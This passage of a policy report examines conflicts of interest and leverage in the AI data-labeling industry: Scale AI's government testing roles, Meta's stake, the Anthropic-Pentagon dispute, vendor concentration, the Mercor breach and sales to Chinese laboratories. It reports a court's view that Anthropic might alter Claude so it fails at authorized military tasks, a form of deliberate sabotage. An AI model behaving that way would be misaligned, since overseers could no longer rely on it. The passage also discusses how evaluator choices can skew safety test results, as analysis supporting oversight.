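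The text in force is therefore older and vaguer. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) is based on two principles, preventing conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment and preventing unfair competitive advantage. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, must look for conflicts as early as possible and deal with significant ones before awarding a contract. They usually do so by restricting, for a fixed period, what the contractor may bid for later. An agency head can waive any of these rules in writing.

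Defense contracting officers have used a revised Part 9 since February 17, 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*. The new text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the old conflict-of-interest provisions nearly word for word and mostly replaces "shall" with "must".

Even the 2025 proposal would have missed some labeling work. It covered commercial services that the government buys directly, but its disclosure clauses didn't extend to subcontracts for commercial services. When Google sent Maven images to the vendor CrowdFlower in 2017, for example, CrowdFlower was working for Google, not the Pentagon. A vendor in a similar position today would probably have nothing to disclose under the proposed clauses.

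All of these rules protect the government as a buyer. An AI developer whose vendor also works for a competitor can't invoke them, so it has to protect itself by contract or leave the vendor.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Several AI developers chose to leave Scale after Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of the company in June 2025. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, went to Meta to lead its AI work and kept his seat on Scale's board. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which all compete with Meta, had bought data from Scale.

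An AI developer reveals a lot about itself when it orders labeling. It may give the vendor an unreleased model, describe what the model does badly and explain what a better answer would look like. For example, a competitor who read the Bard manuals that Scale left publicly accessible online would have learned what Google planned to fix next.

Within days of Meta's purchase, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google was Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year and now planned to leave. Reuters also reported that Microsoft and xAI were looking to pull back. The sources said rivals feared exposing their research priorities to Meta. OpenAI had begun to reduce its orders months earlier, so the purchase can't fully explain its departure. It is unclear whether OpenAI and Google still buy from Scale, so some of the breaks may have been partial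 or temporary.

Scale responded that it remained independent and would continue to protect its customers' data. Meta's stake reportedly carries no votes, which limits its formal power over Scale, though a large shareholder can have influence without voting. Meta might also learn about rivals through Wang's board seat, because directors often see sales figures and plans that would show how much a rival is spending and on what. No independent check of the separation between Meta and Scale's other customers is public.

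Scale's lost business is the only documented harm, and nobody has shown that Meta obtained a competitor's data through its stake. Scale's total revenue still grew in 2025, so other orders, possibly including Meta's own, more than made up for the clients that left. The open manuals were a lapse unrelated to ownership. Any competitor with the link could have read them, though no report shows that one did.

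This is unequal access to information in the everyday sense but not the legal one, because the 2025 definition covers only information that the government provides, and Google's instructions to Scale were private. The closest provision in the Federal Acquisition Regulation applies to a contractor that receives other companies' secrets while advising or assisting the government. The contractor must sign agreements with those companies to protect the information and may not use it for anything else. In the regulation's example, a company that studies lasers for an agency and sees other firms' laser research may not use that research to sell lasers to the government. If Scale received details of an unreleased model in order to advise the Pentagon under an ordinary contract, the same rule would stop it from using them to improve Defense Llama, its own model for military users.

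The customers' reaction suggests that clients can quickly leave a vendor over a conflict when several others offer similar work. But Google could react because Meta's purchase was front-page news. Large technology companies have also invested in other data-work firms, and vendors rarely publish their client lists, so a developer may not know who its vendor's other clients and investors are.

### When the vendor writes the test

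A company that sells training data and also tests models can influence a result without falsifying a score, for example by choosing how much each task counts. Suppose the Pentagon compares two language models on two tasks. Model A scores 80 on summarizing reports and 60 on planning, and model B scores 65 and 75. If summaries make up 70 percent of the total, A wins 74 to 68. If planning makes up 70 percent, B wins 72 to 66. Both weightings are defensible, so whoever sets the weights can determine which model wins.

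Scale's 2024 contract to design tests for the Pentagon's AI office carried a risk of biased ground rules because Scale's customers made some of the models the office might evaluate. Later that year Scale announced Defense Llama, which gave it a model of its own to offer.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation gives a similar example. An agency hires a company to define the performance it will require of rocket fuel, and both sides know that the agency will use the definition to choose a supplier. The company may not then win the contract to supply the fuel. By the same reasoning, if the Pentagon had used Scale's benchmark to choose a language model, Scale shouldn't have been the one to sell it. The rule has exceptions, including one for companies that helped develop the system in question. No public record shows that the Pentagon bought a model based on Scale's benchmark or that Scale competed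 for such a sale, so this is a risk rather than a known harm.

The rocket-fuel rule also restricts only the company that wrote the criteria, so it wouldn't stop a benchmark from favoring a model made by the test writer's best customer or largest shareholder. The specific rule on evaluation doesn't help either, because it requires safeguards when a contractor evaluates its own offers or a competitor's, and Google, for example, is more a customer or former customer of Scale than a competitor. A contracting officer would have to rely on the general principle against conflicting roles.

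The 2025 definition of impaired objectivity includes the interests of affiliates, but Meta might not count as an affiliate of Scale. Procurement law generally treats companies as affiliates when one controls the other or a third party controls both, and Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale carries no votes. Meta could therefore have a large financial interest in a test's outcome without creating a conflict under the affiliate rule.

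### Scale's work for the government's AI testers

Scale also has a testing role outside the military. In February 2025 it announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Scale AI, the two would develop tests together, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding, and developers could then have Scale test their models. A developer could have a model tested once and share the results with safety institutes in several countries, or keep them private. The institute would use the data to inform standards and policy.

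According to Scale's announcement, the government creates benchmarks and "independent entities" run them. Scale was already selling training data to several of the developers who might use the testing service, and four months later Meta bought a stake in Scale.

Scale AI asked for a larger role in May 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the company's agreement to $500 million. Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that Washington depends too much on developers to assess the dangers of their own models. It cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can write tools for breaking into well-protected computer systems. Anthropic alone decided which organizations received early access and time to prepare.

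Scale proposed a national system with third-party evaluators as its "backbone." Government agencies would choose which dangers to examine, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Evaluators would build the tests, run them and report to the government, which would interpret the findings and pass them on to the people responsible for defense. Developers would sign formal agreements to provide access to their models before release. The same evaluators would examine new Chinese models within days of their release. Scale argued that the system could start immediately, without new laws or agencies.

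The 2025 announcement presented a developer's freedom to keep its results private as a selling point, but by 2026 Scale's proposal listed developers' control over what is tested and disclosed among the system's structural problems. The later position is better for the public, since a developer with a bad result has the most reason to hide it. It is also better for Scale, because someone other than the developers would have to do the testing.

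Scale has several interests that could affect its results in different directions. It might be lenient with Meta or with a developer that buys a lot of data, and harsh on Meta's rivals. Alarming results could help it win more government testing work, and developers might pay a data vendor to fix weaknesses found in a test. The proposal doesn't mention Meta's stake in Scale and has no rule for when an evaluator should step aside. The page ends with an advertisement for Scale's data services.

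In Scale's favor, few organizations have the staff, technical experience and model access that such tests need. In 2025 the company argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing operations and would still struggle to keep up with demand. Under its 2026 proposal, government officials who understand pathogens or cyberattacks would define failure at the start and judge the results at the end. Excluding every company that has sold to a developer might leave only evaluators who know much less about how models work.

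The 2025 proposal on conflicts would have let the government accept some risk of impaired objectivity when officials could manage the risk and the benefit of hiring the contractor outweighed it. Officials would first have needed to know about the conflict, which the proposal would have required bidders to disclose.

But government control at both ends leaves the evaluator a lot of discretion in the middle. For example, the evaluator decides how many times to try a dangerous request. If a model complies 5 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries ten times has a 40 percent chance of seeing it comply at least once, while one who tries fifty times has a 92 percent chance. Both could report their results honestly, and an official who read only the first tester's conclusion might think the model was safe. The evaluator also decides how to phrase requests, what tools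 to give the model and how to grade partial help.

Officials could manage much of this risk by asking for every transcript, repeating a sample of the tests themselves or giving the same job to two evaluators with different customers. These measures require some technical skill inside the government, but less than doing all the testing there.

The government already has some of that skill. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how cloud companies and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for use. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations, which mainly establish whether a model is fit for the Pentagon's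 own purposes. That is easier to determine than whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

No public evidence shows that Scale has altered a result for a customer, for Meta or for the government. The conflict would become more serious if a government test decided whether a company could release a model. In an example in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor that helps a regulator process license applications should not consult for any of the applicants during the work or for a reasonable time afterward. The same reasoning would apply equally to selling training data, though that isn't quite consulting, and Scale might then have to choose between testing developers' models and helping to train them.

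### What an other transaction agreement changes

The rules above apply to ordinary procurement contracts, but Scale's largest known defense agreement is an other transaction agreement. Congress exempted such agreements from most of those rules so that the Pentagon could buy new technology faster and from companies that avoid ordinary contracts.

As a result, the agreement isn't automatically subject to the duty to look for organizational conflicts before an award, the restrictions on companies that write specifications or evaluate offers, or the requirement for a written waiver. Officials can still negotiate conflict terms, such as requiring Scale to disclose its customers, keep certain staff apart or refuse to test a model from a company that owns part of Scale. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains such terms.

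The way the Pentagon places orders makes this more important. A military unit could hire Scale to build a system and then to judge whether it works, without any new competition. The 2025 proposal would have required officials working under ordinary contracts to consider conflicts at the award and again with each order. Under Scale's agreement, officials may not have to consider them again after the award.

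The Procurement Integrity Act still applies to these agreements, because the statute that authorizes them, section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code, treats them as procurements for the purposes of that act. The act protects bidders' confidential information and limits when officials may go to work for a contractor.

### People who move between vendors and government

Michael Kratsios was the Pentagon's acting research chief in 2020 and early 2021, then a managing director at Scale, and in 2025 he became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nothing public suggests that he broke a rule in either move. An official who has worked for a vendor may also be harder to mislead about what its product can do.

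Under the Procurement Integrity Act, officials who held certain key roles in a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from the contractor for a year. Criminal law also forbids former officials to represent a company before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on. Current officials may not take part in decisions that affect their own finances, such as one involving a former employer whose shares they still own. Ethics rules also generally keep new officials away from matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency authorizes them to take part.

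These rules cover pay, lobbying and decisions, but a former Pentagon tester may still remember what the department looks for, and a former Scale manager may still prefer the kind of evaluation that Scale sells.

### Clients on opposite sides of a lawsuit

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to drop those two, and it refused.

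Hegseth then announced on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This meant that a vendor that wrote example answers for Anthropic and labeled images for the Pentagon had to give up one of the two clients, even if its work for Anthropic had nothing to do with defense.

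The formal notice, dated March 3, was much narrower. It relied on section 3252 of Title 10, which is meant to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military computer systems. It excluded Anthropic's products and services from purchases involving national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. Under the notice, the same vendor could still sell data to Anthropic. It couldn't put Claude into a product for a national security system, but it could probably use Claude for its own office work, because the rules for section 3252 don't cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally.

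An internal memorandum two days later went further than the notice, though not as far as Hegseth's post. In it, the department's chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems and networks, and required them to write the restriction into all current and future contracts. A vendor that uses Claude to check its annotators' work, for example, would need a different tool for its defense projects.

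As Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, the Pentagon also made a designation under a different law, section 4713 of Title 41. That designation stands for now. The table shows how each measure would affect a vendor with both clients.

| Measure | Selling data to Anthropic | Using Claude in defense work | Status in the latest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, February 27, 2026 | Barred | Barred | Unlawful, California court, August 27, 2026 |
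| Notice under section 3252, March 3, 2026 | Allowed | Barred in national security systems | Unlawful, California court, August 27, 2026 |
| Designation under section 4713, March 2026 | Apparently allowed | Barred | Upheld September 25, 2026; request for rehearing pending on November 20 |

The entry for section 4713 relies on press descriptions. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported in April that the label blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, similarly describes a bar on using the company's products for the department's work. Neither mentions a ban on selling to Anthropic.

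Contractors couldn't have known in February that government lawyers would eventually concede that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the broad ban in his post. At an early hearing, the government's lawyer refused to agree to an order against that part of the post, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California didn't block the measures until March 26. According to the court, several law firms had meanwhile sent clients alerts suggesting that defense contractors might do best to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

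The judge also noted that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, and could have enforced the ban by quietly declining to give new contracts to companies that ignored it. Vendors are especially vulnerable to this pressure when their agreements cap orders instead of guaranteeing an amount. The department could order less from Scale under the $500 million agreement, and outsiders could not prove why.

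No public source names a data-labeling vendor that dropped Anthropic because of the dispute, and it is uncertain whether any vendor had both Anthropic and a defense agency as clients in 2026. Scale listed Anthropic as a customer in early 2024, but their current relationship is unclear. Surge AI and Mercor reportedly work for Anthropic, but public records don't show whether either works for a defense agency. The warnings to contractors and the threat behind them are documented, but for labeling vendors the loss of a client remains a possibility.

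A vendor that served both Anthropic and the Pentagon would also face a problem that no designation addresses. Anthropic might pay it for sample answers in which a model declines to help with mass surveillance, and the Pentagon might pay it for ones in which a model complies. Even if the vendor kept the two orders separate and did both well, its managers would know how each client's instructions were changing while the clients fought over the same question in court.

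The two courts disagreed about how dangerous Anthropic is, although they were applying different laws. The California judge found that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that arguing openly over contract terms doesn't make a company a saboteur. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Huamani, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would fail at tasks the military considered authorized.

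The D.C. court had leaned the same way in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the supply of AI during an active conflict. On October 13 Anthropic asked for another hearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic wins, vendors could use Claude in defense work again where their contracts allowed it. If it loses, the ban on that use stays in place, but vendors could apparently still sell data to Anthropic.

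## How much leverage control over vendors would give

Forcing a vendor to drop a client hurts that client only if it can't get the same work elsewhere. Under Hegseth's February post, vendors with defense contracts would have had to stop selling to Anthropic, but Anthropic could have moved its orders to vendors without defense contracts. A government can steer AI developers through their data suppliers only if those suppliers are a chokepoint, a stage in the supply chain that many producers can't avoid, so that controlling it constrains them all.

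Control over data-labeling vendors is likely to give more leverage if there are few vendors, customers find it expensive to switch between them, no good substitute exists, and a regulator can see who is buying what.

Advanced AI chips largely meet all four. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and moving a large training run to another maker's chips takes a lot of new software. Chinese developers have had good reason to look for a substitute since the United States restricted sales in 2022. Yet Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that they rarely pretrain large models on domestic chips, though they often run finished models on them. Chips are also physical goods that officials can count. Even control over chips is incomplete, because Chinese firms rent data centers in Singapore and Malaysia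 to train on Nvidia hardware, according to TechSpot.

### How few suppliers there are

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one firm's share of the market in percent, and n is the number of firms. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among 100 firms scores 100. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated.

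Only three large vendors have usable revenue figures for 2025. Scale took in about $1 billion and Surge perhaps $1.4 billion. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. If these three firms were the whole market, their shares would be 36, 51 and 13 percent, and the index would be about 4,050. Surge's figure is weakly sourced, but using the $1.2 billion its founder gave for 2024 instead lowers the index only to about 3,900.

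The choice of market matters far more. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading AI laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. If there are five such laboratories, and they split whatever they don't spend with the big three equally among 27 other vendors, the index falls to about 1,300. This assumes 30 vendors in total, the same number SOMO found supplying five large technology companies.

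| Market | Firms | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Labels ordered under NGA's Sequoia contract | 1 | 10,000 |
| The three large vendors with 2025 revenue figures | 3 | About 4,050 |
| Data work for five leading laboratories, on the assumptions above | 30 | About 1,300 |
| Every data-work company in Crunchbase, if all were the same size | Almost 500 | About 20 |

A regulator could therefore have real power over one specialty, such as labeling classified images, and almost none over data work in general. Its power over rubric writing for radiology or merger law would probably fall in between, but nobody publishes revenue by specialty.

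The ranking of firms is also unstable. *Feeding the machine* recounts that Surge's revenue reportedly passed Scale's in 2024. If Mercor earns as much in the second half of 2026 as it did in the first, it will also pass Scale's 2025 total. TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷* reports that the valuation of AfterQuery, a newer vendor, rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September. According to The Information, contracts range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a start-up can reach $10 million in annualized revenue fairly quickly, and none of these firms seems to have a lasting advantage over the next. A high index gives a regulator less control when newcomers can take an incumbent's orders this quickly.

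For the US government, where the suppliers are based may matter more than how many there are. Most of the firms in SOMO's count have headquarters in the United States, so they are subject to American law even if their annotators work elsewhere.

### How easily customers leave

Google's reaction to Meta's investment in Scale suggests that switching vendors is easy. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google would probably have taken longer to plan a departure if Scale had been hard to replace. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* lists rivals that stood to gain, including Mercor, which has a network of experts, and Handshake AI, which has a network of students and graduates.

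However, Reuters reported only a plan, and no public account shows how long the replacement took, what it cost or whether the new labels were as good. No public report links the change to a delayed or weaker Google model, either.

Developers can switch vendors quickly partly because they already use several. The Information found that some laboratories, such as Anthropic, have tried many start-ups, and that individual teams or researchers often sign their own contracts. OpenAI instead has a central team that manages its vendors. In either case, a developer can drop one firm by sending its next order to another already under contract.

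A replacement vendor has to recruit annotators and learn the client's guidelines, and the client has to find out whether the vendor's data is any good. Developers test this by ablation, which means training a model with and without one vendor's data and comparing the results. According to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), Chinese developers now do this vendor by vendor and permanently exclude those whose data doesn't help. Ablation works well for coding, where a program can score the results. It is less informative for borderline refusals, where the developer would have to decide which result was better, so a vendor that has learned a client's views on such cases may be harder to replace.

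Defense agencies seem to switch vendors more slowly than AI labs. NGA gave Scale a one-year bridge contract in July 2024 to keep labeling data for Maven, and awarded the long-term contract to Enabled Intelligence 14 months later. Classified work requires cleared staff and secure buildings, which a new supplier can't arrange in a week. Losing a vendor might therefore constrain the Pentagon more than it would OpenAI.

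Mercor depends on makers of foundation models for nearly all its revenue, and its gross margin was 33 percent in the second quarter, so it has little room to refuse a large customer. The journalist Stephanie Palazzolo likewise judged that data-labeling companies are "not absolutely crucial", because their customers have sometimes cut spending. Zhou (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, instead describes Mercor as an outsourcing company that can take OpenAI and Anthropic by the throat, a phrase Chinese writers commonly use for chokepoints.

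### What developers could use instead

A developer's most direct substitute for a vendor is its own staff. *The data industry is still immature* (tomwong001) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have internal annotation teams, and that researchers at Chinese laboratories spend a lot of time building training environments by hand because they find the quality on the market poor. *Lambert* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarizes a similar finding by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited six Chinese organizations in 36 hours that spring. The two accounts are so alike that they may rest on the same trip, and a short visit can't show how much these laboratories buy.

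Developers can also recruit outside experts themselves. Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan for a task that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). Sixth Tone reports that Chinese internet companies moved labeling for sensitive projects to inland provinces such as Shanxi instead of sending it abroad, because they worried more about leaks than costs. Large developers can afford these options, but a small one can't easily build a network of physicians for a single order, so it depends more on vendors.

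Model-generated feedback replaces another part of a vendor's work, the labeling of preference data. It is cheap and plentiful, but in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiments it matched human choices less often on controversial questions. A developer that lost access to human labels could still produce ordinary preference data, but it would have weaker guidance on the questions where its values matter most.

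Reinforcement-learning environments reduce the need for labels because a program can score thousands of attempts without anyone reading them. They may not reduce the need for vendors, who also sell the environments. tomwong001 relays reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend more than $1 million on a single environment and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. But a developer can keep using an environment after it is delivered, so a regulator who stops a vendor's deliveries would only cut off future environments.

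A developer can also get some of the benefit of the labels a competitor bought by training on the answers of the competitor's model. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* recounts Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek, had trained on Claude's answers on a mass scale. This helps followers more than leaders, because a model's answers are a poor source of skills the model lacks. The companies whose models are copied prohibit the practice in their terms of service and try to block it. A government that wanted to keep expert judgment from Chinese laboratories would have to close this route as well.

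A vendor is easier to replace than the human judgment it organizes, because its experts are mostly contractors who can work for someone else. That judgment may be hard to replace in medicine or law, where a program can't check the answer.

### What a regulator can see

Sales of training data are nearly invisible to regulators today. A dataset can cross a border as a file, and most of what the public knows about vendors' clients comes from journalists or the vendors' own marketing. Subcontracting hides even more, because an official who saw only the first contract wouldn't know who had done the work. Huxiu describes how an order worth 5 million yuan can pass through so many subcontractors that the last firm receives 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5 percent of such a delivery may be carefully labeled and the rest padding.

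Governments could learn more about vendors more easily than they could change the number of suppliers, because a law could require vendors to report some of the records they already keep on their clients and workers. Hovde, policy director at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau monitor annotation companies around the world. Among other risks, the bureau would look for foreign investments in American vendors that might give competitors access to valuable data. Monitoring would be useful even if developers could replace any vendor within a week, because it doesn't depend on threatening to cut developers off from a vendor.

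### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, attackers reportedly breached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software package that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models in the same format. In a supply-chain attack like this one, intruders tamper with a component that many companies install, so they don't have to break into each one separately. On March 30, a group known as Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data.

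Kannegieter writes that the stolen data allegedly included job candidates' profiles, video interviews with experts, source code and other company secrets, and also mentions contractors' Social Security numbers. It is not publicly known how much of the data was finished training data or clients' instructions. The total size is a poor guide, because a few thousand hours of video can take up more space than all the rubrics Mercor has sold.

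The group reportedly asked $1 million for a nonexclusive copy, which would let it sell the same files again. At the time, Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the files contained even one day of finished work, a buyer would have paid less for that work than Mercor did.

Meta paused its contracts within days, reportedly because the files might reveal how AI laboratories develop their models. By July, Dina was describing Meta as a customer Mercor had lost because of the breach. Mercor named OpenAI and Anthropic among its top customers when it approached investors that summer, so both had either stayed or come back. No public finding shows whether the stolen files included their material.

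Several class-action lawsuits followed the breach, and 硅星人Pro lists them among its consequences, along with Meta's pause. The suits concern contractors' personal information, so they are unlikely to establish what happened to developers' secrets. A developer whose methods leaked would have to rely on its own contract with Mercor, and could have good reasons to settle quietly.

Mercor lost Meta as a customer without much visible damage. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 far exceeded the previous year's total, and by November investors valued it at twice as much as a year earlier. Meta also continued to develop models. Mercor and Meta could apparently manage without each other.

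The breach shows how a vendor can expose many developers without any power over them. A developer's secrets can leak if just one of its vendors fails, but its work would stop only if all its vendors refused service and no substitute was adequate. Suppose a developer shares equally sensitive material with five vendors, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If each vendor also had an independent 5 percent chance of cutting off service, the chance of losing all five at once would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

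Using more vendors therefore makes a developer harder to cut off but easier to spy on. The risks from different vendors aren't independent, because vendors may install the same software, as the LiteLLM attack showed, and a government order could make many of them refuse work at once. But an order would have to cover nearly every supplier to cut the developer off, while one careless supplier can expose its secrets.

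Kannegieter concludes that the US government should help protect vendors, perhaps with cybersecurity services like those the National Security Agency offers defense contractors. He also thinks the breach makes chip controls more important, because expert data is so hard to keep from leaking. Both recommendations are based on vendors' vulnerability, and neither requires the ability to deny anyone their services.

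### Sales to Chinese laboratories

The four tests can be applied to vendors' sales to Chinese laboratories. On August 5, 2026, Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. According to *The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter that retells the Forbes report, two data-labeling entrepreneurs supplied the figure, based on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter lists Surge, Mercor and AfterQuery among the sellers, and later accounts of the Forbes report add Turing.

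The $500 million estimate may be too high. About 2 percent of Mercor's second-quarter revenue came from Chinese laboratories. If Mercor took in $350 million that quarter, this would be $7 million, or $28 million over a year. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Unless its Chinese revenue is far above that minimum, more than $400 million would have to come from Surge, Turing and smaller firms, and Surge's entire revenue was probably $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion a year. Huxiu puts China's whole core budget for high-end data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or roughly $290 million. Both estimates can be right only if much of the $500 million pays for simpler work.

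Even at $500 million, the average is about $83 million for each laboratory, a twelfth of what Hovde thinks a leading laboratory spends on annotation. But the money may buy a lot. Tencent's list of requests at a machine-learning conference in Seoul included training data for finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, according to the newsletter. Chinese laboratories often buy ready-made datasets, which include useful questions and rules for grading the answers, so a buyer can skip some of the trial and error that an earlier customer paid for.

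ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published more evidence on November 11. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the newsletter's investigation connected nine vendors to work for Chinese laboratories: the four named above, plus Invisible, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI and Eaglepoint. The evidence was stronger for some firms than for others. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold Alibaba reinforcement-learning environments for software engineering. The investigation did not establish that any vendor had sold environments involving cybersecurity or biology, the areas with the most obvious military uses.

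Such products can improve a Chinese model. In a guide dated September 1, Mercor described further training of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks prepared by Mercor's specialists. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16 to 27 percent. Mercor doesn't say that Alibaba bought the tasks, and anyone can download Qwen3.5. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a major part in improving two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. This seems to conflict with Lambert's impression that Chinese laboratories build their own environments. They may both buy and build them, or their practice may have changed between 2025 and the visit.

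Two of the vendors have also worked for the US government. Surge has listed the Army and the Air Force among its customers, and Guancha's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), citing Forbes, describes its contracts with them as small. Surge is therefore another dual-client vendor, or at least was one, since the contract dates aren't clear. Mercor told its staff in late July 2026 that it had won a federal contract, but the reports don't name the agency.

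### The attempt to make vendors choose

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants vendors to choose between the US government and customers such as Tencent, which the Pentagon listed as a Chinese military company in January 2025. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes him on August 30 as saying that government contractors should not be "helping a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI". None of the four vendors named in the article responded to it.

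A vendor has a commercial reason to comply only if it expects more profit from U.S. government work than from China. Scale, which has a defense agreement worth up to $500 million, withdrew from a deal with ByteDance in 2024, citing national security. AfterQuery would lose at least $50 million a year by leaving China and has no publicly known federal contract of comparable size, so McCaul's demand gives it little reason to stop. If Surge and Mercor left the Chinese market to keep their government work but AfterQuery stayed, Chinese laboratories could still buy from AfterQuery.

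A general ban would avoid that problem. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, Dagher (2026) argues that policymakers have restricted chips but ignored data companies, and that existing law is enough to stop data sales to China. If so, supporters of a ban could avoid a long fight in Congress. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covers an October report in which the group CASE warned that the sales endanger national security and American technological leadership.

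No ban appears to be in force as of early December 2026, and public accounts of the dispute mention no bill that would impose one. Mercor's chief executive openly confirmed that month that the company had Chinese clients and put their share of revenue at less than 1 percent, according to Kulikova's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian account of a Forbes report. Sales to them may have fallen since the second quarter, or he may have been counting a longer period.

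A founder of Scale and Ali Ansari, who heads a competitor called Micro1, had criticized Mercor's sales to China. In response, Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that the company was helping Chinese clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics have a commercial interest in the dispute, since a customer worried about leaks might move its orders to their companies. But they also raise a fair question about how to distinguish general experience from a client's methods, and an outsider can't answer it without seeing what each client received.

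Vendors' sales to Chinese developers may grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who know of Mercor's plan to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek more customers there, including Chinese developers. Appen, which sold language data to US military agencies until 2020, has also turned increasingly to Chinese developers, according to Palazzolo.

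Objections to a ban come from both countries. Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that it would hurt American open-source AI because only the two or three richest labs could afford their own networks of experts. His argument seems to be that vendors need many buyers to pay for ready-made datasets, so losing Chinese buyers would raise prices for small American developers. This is plausible for AfterQuery, but less so for Mercor if China really provides only 1 or 2 percent of its revenue.

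*Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, argues that both countries gain from a trade in which American firms offer expert work and Chinese firms offer cheap basic annotation. It also warns that foreign customers will distrust American companies that might abandon them under political pressure, and that restrictions only encourage China to become self-reliant. The newspaper has an obvious interest in discouraging a ban, but its claim about self-reliance is easy to check against what Chinese suppliers are already doing.

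### Chinese suppliers

China was building its own vendors before anyone in Washington proposed a ban. 硅星人Pro reports that UniPat was in talks in September 2026 to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The possible investors included Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models and could also be its customers. On June 3, the National Data Administration, a Chinese government agency, called for industry experts to take a larger part in annotation, including annotation for reinforcement learning.

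Chinese vendors may not be ready to replace American ones. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a company with just $30 million in orders, so investors were paying for expected growth. Huxiu reports that padded deliveries are common enough that developers are blacklisting suppliers. Tencent also looked to buy in Seoul, which it would have had less reason to do if the domestic market were already good.

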